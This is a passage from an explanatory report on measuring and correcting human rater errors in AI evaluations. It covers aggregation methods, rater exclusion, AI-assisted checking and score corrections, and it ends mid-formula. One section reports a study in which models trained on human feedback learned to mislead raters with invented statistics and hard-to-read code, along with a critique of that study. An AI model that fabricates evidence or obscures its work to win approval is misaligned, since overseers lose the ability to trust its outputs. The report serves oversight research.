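All these figures assume that judges make errors independently, and there are reasons to doubt that. After several hundred proofs, the project began showing judges a summary by the model o4-mini that listed possible problems in each proof. Judges said this made them faster and more accurate. The researchers checked whether the judges now agreed more often with o4-mini's own verdicts and found no significant change, which is reassuring about the verdicts as a whole. But two judges who read the same list could both look less carefully for flaws that aren't on it, and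 their errors would then overlap.

Shared mistakes of this kind look like consensus. If two judges each err independently on 5% of 1,000 proofs, they agree on 905. If 50 of the proofs instead contain a subtle gap that both judges always miss, and the judges still err independently on 5% of the other 950, they agree on all 50 and on about 860 of the rest, or 910 in total. Agreement rises slightly, from 90.5% to 91%, although each judge's error rate almost doubles, to nearly 10%.

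### Settling disagreements

When two raters disagree, the organisers can ask a third, usually more experienced, person to decide, which is called adjudication. In the example with purely independent errors, the two judges disagree on 95 of the 1,000 proofs. If the adjudicator settles all of these correctly, only the two or three proofs that both judges got wrong keep a wrong label. With the shared gap, about 52 wrong labels remain, because proofs that both judges accepted never reach the adjudicator. The organisers can find some of these by also sending the adjudicator a random sample of the agreed cases, without saying which ones they are.

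The adjudicator should know the raters' reasons but preferably not their names. A note such as "the case n = 2 is missing" can settle a dispute in a minute, but an adjudicator who sees a senior colleague's name may simply defer to that person. In the Open Proof Corpus, the coordinator also used disagreements to improve the instructions, and spoke to judges who were often involved in them. Most disagreements, however, arose because a judge had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions couldn't have prevented.

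### Majority vote and the Dawid–Skene method

Crowd campaigns often collect three or more labels per solution and combine them with a formula. A majority vote gives every rater the same weight, which is wasteful if some are much better than others. Dawid and Skene published an alternative in 1979 that estimates each rater's error rates and the true labels together, even without an answer key.

Suppose that three raters judge 2,000 solutions, half of them correct. All three reject 10% of correct solutions. Rater A accepts 10% of incorrect ones, but B and C are lenient and accept 40%. If their errors are independent, the labels will look like this on average (the organisers see only the first two columns):

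| Labels | Solutions | Truly correct | Truly incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts, B and C accept | 745 | 729 | 16 |
| A accepts, B and C split | 210 | 162 | 48 |
| A accepts, B and C reject | 45 | 9 | 36 |
| A rejects, B and C accept | 225 | 81 | 144 |
| A rejects, B and C split | 450 | 18 | 432 |
| A rejects, B and C reject | 325 | 1 | 324 |

The method starts by taking the majority vote as the provisional truth, so 1,180 solutions (59%) count as correct. It then compares each rater's judgements with these labels. Rater A seems to reject 19.1% of correct solutions and accept 5.5% of incorrect ones. Raters B and C each seem to reject 8.9% of correct solutions and accept 27.4% of incorrect ones.

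It then uses these rates to re-estimate the probability that each solution is correct. For example, A may reject a solution that B and C accept. Since 59% of solutions are correct, the probability that a solution is correct and gets these ratings is 0.59 × 0.191 × 0.911 × 0.911, or about 0.094. The probability that it is incorrect and gets them is 0.41 × 0.945 × 0.274 × 0.274, or about 0.029. The chance that this solution is correct is therefore 0.094 / (0.094 + 0.029), or 76%, whereas the majority vote had treated it as certain.

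The method then estimates the raters' error rates again, using these new probabilities in place of the provisional labels, and uses those rates to update the probabilities. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The 76% falls to 68%, then 64%, and eventually settles at 36%, which is the true share (81 of 225). The estimated error rates also settle at their true values. The method therefore labels these 225 solutions incorrect, against the majority.

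In this example, the majority vote labels 88.2% of the solutions correctly, which is worse than the 90% A achieves alone. Dawid–Skene labels 91.4% correctly. Compared with the majority vote, it reduces false acceptances from 208 to 64 but increases false rejections from 28 to 109, so organisers who especially want to avoid rejecting good work might set a different threshold.

The gain depends on how the raters err. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the methods on simulated annotators, some adversarial, with three to seven votes per item. Dawid–Skene beat the majority vote by six to seven percentage points, and by about three without adversarial annotators. Its lead grew to 8.7 to 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they marked negatives as positive. A simpler scheme that gave each annotator a single weight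 barely improved on the majority vote. However, the simulated votes were independent, which is the ideal case for Dawid–Skene.

The method can misjudge all three raters if B and C copy their verdicts from the same chatbot. B and C never disagree, so the estimates that fit the data best treat their shared label as the truth and give both of them an error rate of zero. A, who is honest and careful, then seems to be the only one who makes mistakes. Including enough items with known labels would help, because copied mistakes on those items would count against B and C. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark of video and audio, fixed the labels of a trusted subset in advance and used that subset for the first estimates of each annotator's error rates.

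*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* describes GLAD, a method that gives each rater an ability α and each item an easiness β, and sets the probability of a correct label at 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)). When α and β are both positive, this probability is always above one half, which doesn't fit a wrong solution convincing enough to fool most competent raters. With enough votes, GLAD will assign a high probability to such a solution being correct.

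### Strict and lenient raters

Some raters grade the same work more harshly than others. Schools and testing companies have long used statistical models to correct for this, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025) apply one to AI in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*. In the simplest version, with only two labels, the log-odds that a rater accepts a solution equal the solution's quality minus the rater's severity. A lenient rater with severity −1 has an 88% chance of accepting a solution of quality 1, while a strict rater with severity +1 has a 50% chance. The full model also accounts for how demanding each criterion is and how each rater uses the scale, since some people rarely give the highest or lowest grades.

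To separate solution quality from rater severity, raters have to grade some of the same solutions. If one group grades only model X and another only model Y, a low score for Y could mean poor solutions or strict graders, and no formula can separate the two explanations.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed and adjusted the grades that 15 raters had given to news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models. In the raw averages, T5 scored highest of the models. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other sources, including the human-written summaries. The researchers attribute the change to unusually harsh raters.

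The size of the change is surprising, because most raters had graded all 19 summaries of each article they saw, so a harsh rater should have lowered every model's score without much effect on the order. The researchers also had to fit the statistical model separately for each source because they could not estimate a joint version, so it isn't clear that the adjusted scores share one scale. They call the results a proof of concept, which seems right. During a campaign, the severity estimates are probably more useful for deciding which raters to talk to than for adjusting scores. They only measure severity relative to the other raters, so they won't show when all the raters are too lenient.

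### How many raters per solution

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) used simulations at Google to study how to divide a fixed number of ratings between items and raters per item. The simulations varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the raters per item from 1 to 500, and tested how reliably each combination could detect a real difference between two models. In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that capturing the full range of opinion often takes more than ten. But if the aim is only to check whether a model matches the majority label, adding items helps more than adding raters. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough with the right split.

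The data came from subjective tasks, such as judging whether a comment is toxic, where disagreement is part of what the researchers want to measure. The advice about majority labels is more relevant to judging whether a solution is correct. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports a result consistent with that advice, that rating *n* documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice.

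But a stable result can still be wrong. The raters from the start of this report accept 20% of incorrect solutions and reject 10% of correct ones. If a model's true score is 50%, a campaign that uses 1,000 judgements to rate 1,000 solutions once each would report about 55%, with a standard error of 1.6 points. If it instead had five raters judge each of 200 solutions, it would report a majority score of about 52.5%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The second figure is closer to the truth on average but much noisier. Rating more solutions once each is usually better for comparing two models that raters misjudge at the same rates. When the judgements are used as training labels, each wrong label matters, so extra raters or an adjudicator may be worth the money.

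A pilot can help to choose the number of raters per item. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by AI models, used the correlation ρ between two raters' scores for the same drawing. An average score with a reliability of 0.75 requires 3(1 − ρ)/ρ raters, rounded up. For creativity, the reported reliabilities imply a ρ of about 0.32, which means seven raters. But the pilot covered only 30 drawings, and at the lower end of the plausible range ρ was about 0.21, which means twelve, the number chosen for the campaign. Like any method based on agreement, this calculation can't detect a bias that all the raters share.

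### Removing raters

The checks will eventually identify a rater whose labels look worthless. Removing that person's work can noticeably change the results. Suppose 71 of 75 raters judge 75% of solutions correctly and the other four perform at chance level, 50%. The mean accuracy is (71 × 75 + 4 × 50) / 75 = 73.7%. Removing the four raises it to 75%.

Whether removing these raters improves the data depends on why they scored 50%. If they clicked without reading, their labels carry no information about the solutions and should be removed. If they read carefully and couldn't tell right from wrong, their labels are still poor training data, but in a legibility study they are part of the result, because they show that some readers can't check these solutions. A mean of 75% would hide that. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four raters whose results looked like guessing, but such results alone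 can't distinguish the two cases. Timing logs, written reasons and a short conversation might distinguish them.

It is also hard to tell from a few judgements whether a rater is doing better than chance. A rater who is right 75% of the time will get 14 or fewer out of 20 about 38% of the time, and a standard test can't distinguish such a score from guessing. Even with 200 judgements, the test will usually fail to show that a rater whose true accuracy is 55% is better than a coin flip.

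Removing the lowest-scoring raters raises the mean measured accuracy even when they are no worse than the others. If all 75 raters have a true accuracy of 75% and judge 20 solutions each, dropping the bottom four raises the mean by about one percentage point through luck alone. With 200 solutions each, it raises the mean by about a third of a point. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging raters below the 2.5th or above the 97.5th percentile of severity. This is reasonable for deciding who needs more training, but it will flag about four of any 75 raters, however good they all are.

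For these reasons, organisers should write down the exclusion rule before they see any results. Otherwise, they can try cut-offs of 50%, 55% and 60% and keep the one that gives the most pleasing difference between models, perhaps without realising it. A good rule uses evidence from outside the main results, such as hidden items or a failed identity check, and sets how many judgements a rater must have made before it applies. If the rule excludes a rater, others should judge the same solutions, so that no model loses more labels than the rest. Publishing the results with and without the excluded raters lets readers see how much the exclusions changed them.

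## When the solution itself misleads the rater

Organisers who test their raters, pay them fairly and remove the careless ones will still collect some wrong labels, because a wrong solution can convince a qualified, attentive rater. It may have a confident tone, an invented quotation or code that is hard to follow, or it may contain more than the rater has time to check. Raters often make the same mistake on such a solution, and agreement checks then miss it.

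### Three minutes for a long text

Wen and colleagues measured how often raters accept wrong answers, and whether they do so more often after a model is trained on human feedback. In the reading task, 35 freelancers saw a question about a long text, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to choose the right answer and could consult the text. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and had raters judge a model's output from before and after training. Raters didn't know which version they were judging, and none saw the same question twice.

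For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

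| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False acceptance rate after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All rating errors before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All rating errors after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

Training hardly changed how often the model was right, but raters approved its output 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so a different mix of questions can't explain the increase. Raters didn't make less effort either, since they used the full three minutes for both versions in the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). Most raters made more errors on the trained model's output, including nine of the ten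 students who judged programs and 71% and 76% of the raters in the two reading comparisons, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people.

But the raters were doing badly before training too. They were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, and guessing between the two possible answers would have made them wrong half of the time. A group that knew the answer to about one question in six and guessed the rest would do as well. The time limit probably explains much of this. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which take about 15 minutes to read, so most raters must have relied on the model's argument and whatever they could find by skimming. After the task-specific training, they were wrong more than half of the time.

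The raters' written reasons show what convinced them. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented statistics, and the rater cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The untrained model also invented evidence, but its evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and in some arguments it switched from defending one answer to defending the other.

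The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Raters who couldn't follow the code relied on their tests instead. The untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test, but one of the trained model's passed all four tests that a rater wrote, though it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The rater said they were certain that it was correct, but they may have been less sure, because the pay scheme favoured claims of certainty.

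### A flaw in the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the study's code and found that the model often lacked the information needed to answer correctly. During training on the reading task, the software kept only about the first tenth of a typical text. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the text, so they could only score how plausible an argument sounded. When the critics repeated the original training, the model learned to choose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

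They then corrected the set-up for one of the three comparisons, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full text, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study.

The critics attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but their own results are less clear. In a further run, they kept the newer model and the reasoning step but shortened the texts again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but, unlike in the original set-up, didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to be right, but the change of model or the reasoning step must also have affected the result.

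The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics did not rerun this experiment.

When Chandna and colleagues raised these points, the original authors defended their choices as realistic, saying that popular training software often shortens long inputs and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They had withheld the text from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They still describe the effect as unintended, though they accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

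The reply has some merit, because a rater with three minutes does judge an argument without having read most of the text. But those raters could at least look something up, which the reward model could not. A developer who wanted right answers would also be unlikely to hide most of the text from the model that has to give them. The original paper presented its training as standard practice and did not mention either choice.

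The critics did not repeat the human experiment, and their findings don't change how often raters accepted those wrong answers. The measured error rates still show that careful people can do worse than chance when a wrong argument is persuasive enough. The study is much weaker evidence that ordinary training on human feedback makes models more misleading. Wen and colleagues themselves found that false acceptances rose far less when they rewarded the model for being correct.

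### A proof that experts first believed

Expert readers can also accept a wrong solution, as happened in the first batch of First Proof. On 5 February 2026, its organisers released ten lemmas (minor theorems used to prove larger ones) from their own unpublished work and gave everyone about a week to prove them with AI. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of these, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*.

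Six days after posting the proofs, OpenAI withdrew its claim about one of them. It had initially believed its attempt at problem 2 was likely correct, but the organisers' official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians led it to consider the attempt incorrect (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). The organisers had published their own solutions in *First Proof Solutions and Comments* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), with a discussion of the best responses they had obtained from public AI systems, to help experts assess such proofs.

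For some problems, OpenAI used human judgement to choose the best of a few attempts, which makes it easier to end up with a convincing wrong proof. If four attempts are all wrong and a reader has an independent 20% chance of accepting each one, the chance that they accept at least one is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. OpenAI also asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after expert feedback. It doesn't say whether problem 2 was one of these cases, and it acknowledges that its process was less clean than a controlled evaluation.

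Google DeepMind's system appeared to solve six of the problems, but experts disagreed about one of its proofs, as Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Howlett describes two ways the models' errors escape notice. A proof may cite a real result but overstate its strength, or the crucial mistake may be deep in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said of such errors, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!"

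Experience with human proofs can mislead a referee who is checking a model's proof. A person who uses a field's vocabulary fluently has usually mastered its basic facts, so a referee can read the routine steps quickly and concentrate on the difficult ones. A model's fluency is much weaker evidence that it has the basic facts right, so referees may have to check the routine steps as well, which takes far longer.

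### Too little time or too little knowledge

Scientific American reports that reviewing a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more, while the referees for First Proof's second batch met for two days. Even short solutions can be too long for the time available. At 250 words a minute, a rater could read fewer than 190 words in the 45 seconds in Kirchner and colleagues' campaign, with no time left to check them. A solution that works through the problem in three ways can easily be longer.

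More time won't help much if the rater lacks a concept needed to recognise the error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 crowd workers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and included several kinds of error. Workers caught 82% of the misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that breached the definitions in the instructions. Only 21% of workers correctly judged one figure that was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the difference between two accounting methods.

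Workers spent an average of 55 seconds on each table, whether or not they judged it correctly. The simple correlation between time spent on the whole task and accuracy was close to zero, but workers who spent longer were somewhat more accurate once the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other characteristics. Extra time may therefore help a little, though most workers missed the errors that depended on the definitions even with those definitions on every screen.

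When most raters miss an error, adding more raters makes a majority vote less likely to catch it. If each rater independently has a 31% chance of catching the error, a majority of three will catch it 23% of the time, and a majority of five 18% of the time. One rater who understands the definitions would help more than any number of extra raters who don't.

### Tone, length and layout

Even if raters have the time and knowledge they need, the style of a solution can influence them. Wen and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 as evidence that people approve flawed responses for their style. Hosking and colleagues examined assertive answers, and Kabir and colleagues examined verbose ones. The effect of length is hard to isolate, because a longer answer may also be more complete. One remedy is to rewrite an answer so that only its style changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used this approach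 for length, structure, jargon and flattery, and collected judgements from crowd workers.

People may be less sensitive to layout than AI judges. In a small experiment for *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers, one formatted with markdown (headings, lists and bold type) and the other in plain prose. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, with a margin of error of 13 points, so they may have had no real preference. Four of the five AI judges chose it almost every time. If raters get help from an AI judge, its preference for a layout could influence their verdicts.

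A preference for headings isn't a mistake when the question is which answer is better, since headings can make an answer easier to read. But they shouldn't affect whether a solution is correct. Organisers can test this on their own raters by preparing a plain and a polished version of each solution, with the same steps and the same errors, and showing each rater one version at random. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

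| | Plain version | Polished version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 85% | 92% |
| Incorrect solutions accepted | 20% | 32% |
| Accuracy, if half are correct | 82.5% | 80% |

Accuracy barely changes, but the false acceptance rate rises by more than half.

### Critiques and evidence

If a solution is too long or difficult for the rater, an AI model can help check it, for example by writing a critique that points to possible errors. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an early success, in which critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries than they did alone. But raters also have to recognise when a solution has no flaws, and if a critique lists a flaw that isn't there, they may reject good work.

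McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find errors in code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than it did alone. Jain and colleagues also note that, according to McAleese's team, critiques that cover more problems tend to include more invented ones.

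Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which kind of help works best. Their raters checked whether sentences written by AI were factually accurate. An AI checker was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences and individual raters on 75.1%. But the checker did worse than people on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, so the researchers concentrated on these. They divided raters into ten groups. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the checker's work, such as its search results, quotations from sources, reasoning, verdict and confidence.

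Only the raters who saw search results and quotations, without the checker's reasoning or verdict, did significantly better than raters with no help. When the checker's verdict was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached around 85% when the checker was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

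Evidence also improved the final labels. Labels taken from the AI where it was confident, and from the majority vote of unaided raters elsewhere, were 89.3% accurate over the whole set. Giving those raters the evidence raised accuracy to 91.3%. By a later round, the raters had more practice and unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped, and raters who saw the checker's full output, with its verdict and confidence, were less accurate than raters with no help. A campaign that introduces AI help should therefore keep a group of unaided raters throughout, so that the organisers notice if the help stops working.

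For a mathematical solution, the equivalent of a quotation might be the exact statement of a theorem the solution cites, or the result of redoing a calculation. In the paint problem, a note that 1,150 divided by 400 is 2.875 would let the rater find the mistake without being told the solution is wrong. Nobody seems to have compared this kind of help with a full critique in a large trial on mathematical solutions.

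*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) provides some evidence on judging critiques, using mathematics problems from China's university entrance examination. People were right 53.1% of the time when they critiqued an AI's answers, and 56.3% of the time when they judged the AI's critiques of those answers. The AI's own answers were right 46.1% of the time. These percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 128. If that was the number of judgements, people got only four more right when judging critiques than when critiquing answers.

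The largest recent study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including factual questions, reasoning problems and records of AI agents that might have acted unsafely. The majority answer of three unaided raters was right on 62.5% of the items, and Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%, but the raters were right on about 500 of the items that Sonnet got wrong.

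Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help. In one, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order and without Sonnet's confidence in them. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| | Answers from Sonnet | Smaller questions from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Rater accuracy on all items, without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
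| Rater accuracy on all items, with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| On items the model got wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| On items the model got wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the raters now corrected only about 280 of Sonnet's mistakes. On a set of questions about deception, Sonnet sometimes ranked a wrong answer first but also listed the right one. In those cases, raters who chose a listed answer picked the right one only 11% of the time, even though they couldn't see the ranking. Gemini's approach was meant to leave uncertain parts to people, but on a set of cultural questions it had already filled in 96% of the answers.

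Shi and colleagues note that these comparisons are observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. But Jain and colleagues, who assigned separate groups to each condition, found a similar pattern when they showed raters the AI's reasoning and verdict. Together, the studies suggest that organisers should judge AI help mainly by whether raters still catch the AI's mistakes, because overall accuracy can hide a decline in their ability to do so.

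### Verdicts that are already filled in

Some campaigns go further and fill in a label for the rater to confirm or correct. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators assigned themes to quotations from community discussions. Some worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by a model, either as text or already highlighted on the form. Annotators who saw suggestions took longer on average, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident, and their labels moved significantly towards the model's.

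When the researchers used these labels to evaluate the model, its measured performance rose. The same could happen in a campaign that tests an AI judge against human labels. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of solutions and an unaided rater on 85%, with independent errors. They will agree on 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71% of solutions. If the rater copies the judge's verdict half the time, they will agree on 85.5%. The judge will seem much better, although it hasn't changed and the rater's accuracy has fallen to 82.5%.

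The themes were a matter of interpretation, so annotators may have accepted a suggestion because it was as good as their own. Raters who check a calculation have less room for interpretation. But when the verdict depends on whether a gap is "minor", they could easily adopt a suggested label.

Suggestions can also make raters agree with each other. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that four people rated a research paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 after reading the same AI-written critique, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but Beck (2025) warns in *Improving Annotation Quality* that studies of pre-filled labels often measure quality by agreement between raters, which may overestimate quality when everyone has seen the same suggestion.

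The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues tested what makes people correct a suggestion. All workers marked a suggested value as correct or incorrect, and half of them also had to type in the right value if they chose "incorrect". The workers who had to type in corrections rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more wrong values through but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was similar, at 68% compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics.

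The result supports asking for a similar amount of work for either verdict. It can't show how much the suggestions themselves influenced people, because every worker saw one.

Two other changes had little effect. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of workers did not improve accuracy, perhaps because the bonus was only £0.75 or because the difficult tables were beyond most people's knowledge. Workers did not become noticeably more careful after seeing three wrong suggestions at the start, so a few planted errors may not be enough to keep raters alert.

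Attitudes to AI made more difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more of the wrong values and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more of the right ones. Selecting only sceptics would be a crude remedy, and in a legibility study it would make the raters less like ordinary readers. Having raters record their own verdict first is simpler, and Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced people's reliance on an AI's advice. But raters then have to judge every solution themselves, so organisers lose most of the time that pre-filled labels were meant to save.

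## How rating errors change reported accuracy and legibility

A model's score rises when raters accept its wrong solutions and falls when they reject its correct ones. How far it moves depends on the false acceptance rate *a*, the false rejection rate *r*, and the model's true accuracy *p*, the share of its solutions that are correct.

### From true accuracy to reported accuracy

Correct solutions make up a share *p* of the total, and raters accept 1 − *r* of them. Incorrect solutions make up the remaining 1 − *p*, and raters accept *a* of those. The reported accuracy *q* is the share of all solutions that raters accept, so it is the sum of the two:

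*q* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

Suppose that *a* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.1. A model with a true accuracy of 60% scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%, and one with a true accuracy of 70% scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. The rating errors shrink the 10-point difference in true accuracy to a 7-point difference in scores.

Suppose raters accept a fraction *a* of wrong solutions and reject a fraction *r* of correct ones. A model with true accuracy *p* then has a reported accuracy of *q* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *r*)*p*, so the reported difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by 1 − *a* − *r*. With *a* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.1, this factor is 0.7. A model that is always wrong would score 20%, and a model that is always right would score 90%. Detecting the smaller difference with the same confidence takes about twice as many solutions, because 1/0.7² is roughly 2.

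The same raters can overstate one model's accuracy and understate another's. The two kinds of error cancel when a model's true accuracy *p* equals *a*/(*a* + *r*), which is 67% in this example. Weaker models score too high and stronger ones too low, so a model with a true accuracy of 95% would score 86.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with *a* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.1, where the errors cancel at 75%.

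A score can be almost right even though many labels are wrong, because false positives and false negatives offset each other. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes an automatic judge that made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. Those 24 errors moved the overall rate by only 4 percentage points.

### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *r*).

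For the model that scored 62%, this gives (0.62 − 0.2)/0.7 = 60%, its true accuracy. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Rogan and Gladen wanted to estimate how common a disease is from a test that misses some patients and wrongly flags some healthy people.

Most recent work applies the correction to AI judges and takes human labels as the truth. The arithmetic is the same when crowd workers provide the cheap labels and expert labels are taken as the truth. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) treats both AI judges and human annotators as classifiers that produce pass rates.

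The denominator, 1 − *a* − *r*, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for perfect raters and 0 for raters who accept wrong solutions as often as right ones. If J is 0, every model gets the same score, *a*, and no formula can recover the true accuracies.

Organisers have to estimate *a* and *r* to apply the correction. If raters accept 20 of 100 solutions known to be incorrect, *a* could plausibly be between 0.12 and 0.28 (two standard errors either way). A score of 62% would be corrected to 64% at the lower limit and 55% at the upper limit. Estimating *r* from 100 correct solutions adds about as much uncertainty. If the score comes from 1,000 ratings, the 95% margin of error is ±3 points before the correction and ±8 points after it.

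Corrected intervals are wider, but they contain the true accuracy more often. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, they contained it about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at the few values where the errors nearly cancel. On data from Chatbot Arena, where the true figure was the share of human votes a model won, the corrected intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

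With very few known labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. In the audit of recommendations, one error rate for a film dataset was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The researchers kept the raw rates as their main result.

Lee and colleagues suggest dividing the known labels unequally between correct and incorrect solutions. They start with a pilot of about ten of each, then aim for a ratio of incorrect to correct of (1/*q* − 1) × √(*a*/*r*). For a score of 62% this ratio is 0.87, so an equal split is nearly ideal. For 30% it is 3.3, because most of the solutions are wrong and the false acceptance rate matters more.

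These rates can be misleading when they are measured on hidden test items, which are usually easier than the real work. If raters accept only 10% of the incorrect hidden items but 20% of the incorrect solutions in the real work, the corrected figure will be (0.62 − 0.1)/0.8 = 65%, which is further from the truth than the raw score of 62%.

### When the worse model scores higher

As long as *a* and *r* are the same for every model and J is above zero, rating errors shrink the gaps between models' scores but don't change their order. Differential error, where the error rates vary between models, can reverse the order. Suppose a third model is right 55% of the time, and raters accept 90% of its correct solutions but also 40% of its wrong ones, because its mistakes are so convincing. It will score 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 67.5%, ahead of the 62% for the model that is right 60% of the time.

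With 1,000 solutions per model, this false lead of 5.5 points would be statistically significant by the usual test. The worse model's reported accuracy would have matched the better model's at a false acceptance rate of 28%, which is 8 points above the better model's rate. Wen and colleagues found that false acceptance rates rose by 18 to 24 points after training on human feedback.

Organisers often save expert time by estimating one pair of error rates and applying it to every model. Here, that would make the comparison worse. With *a* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.1 for both models, the corrected accuracies are 60% and 67.9%, and the false lead grows from 5.5 points to 7.9. Using the average false acceptance rate of 0.3 gives 53.3% and 62.5%, a false lead of 9.2 points. A shared correction divides the gap by a number between 0 and 1, so it widens the gap but cannot reverse it. Only correcting each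 model with its own error rates gives the true accuracies, 60% and 55%.

Rating errors are a problem for any benchmark that compares models with different writing styles. If one model's solutions are harder to check than another's, raters' error rates will probably differ between the two models, and the reported difference in accuracy will partly reflect the difference in legibility.

### A few expert labels and many cheap ones

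Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a newer method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need *a* and *r*. Experts label a random sample of the solutions, which the ordinary raters also judge. The raters' acceptance rate on this sample minus the experts' rate shows how far off the raters' score is, and organisers subtract this difference from the raters' score on the remaining solutions.

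Suppose raters accept 62% of 1,000 solutions. On a further random sample of 200, they accept 126 (63%) and experts accept 121 (60.5%). The raters were 2.5 percentage points too generous on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 62% − 2.5% = 59.5%.

A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the experts' rate and adjusts it with the cheap labels:

estimate = experts' rate on the sample + λ × (raters' rate on the rest − raters' rate on the sample).

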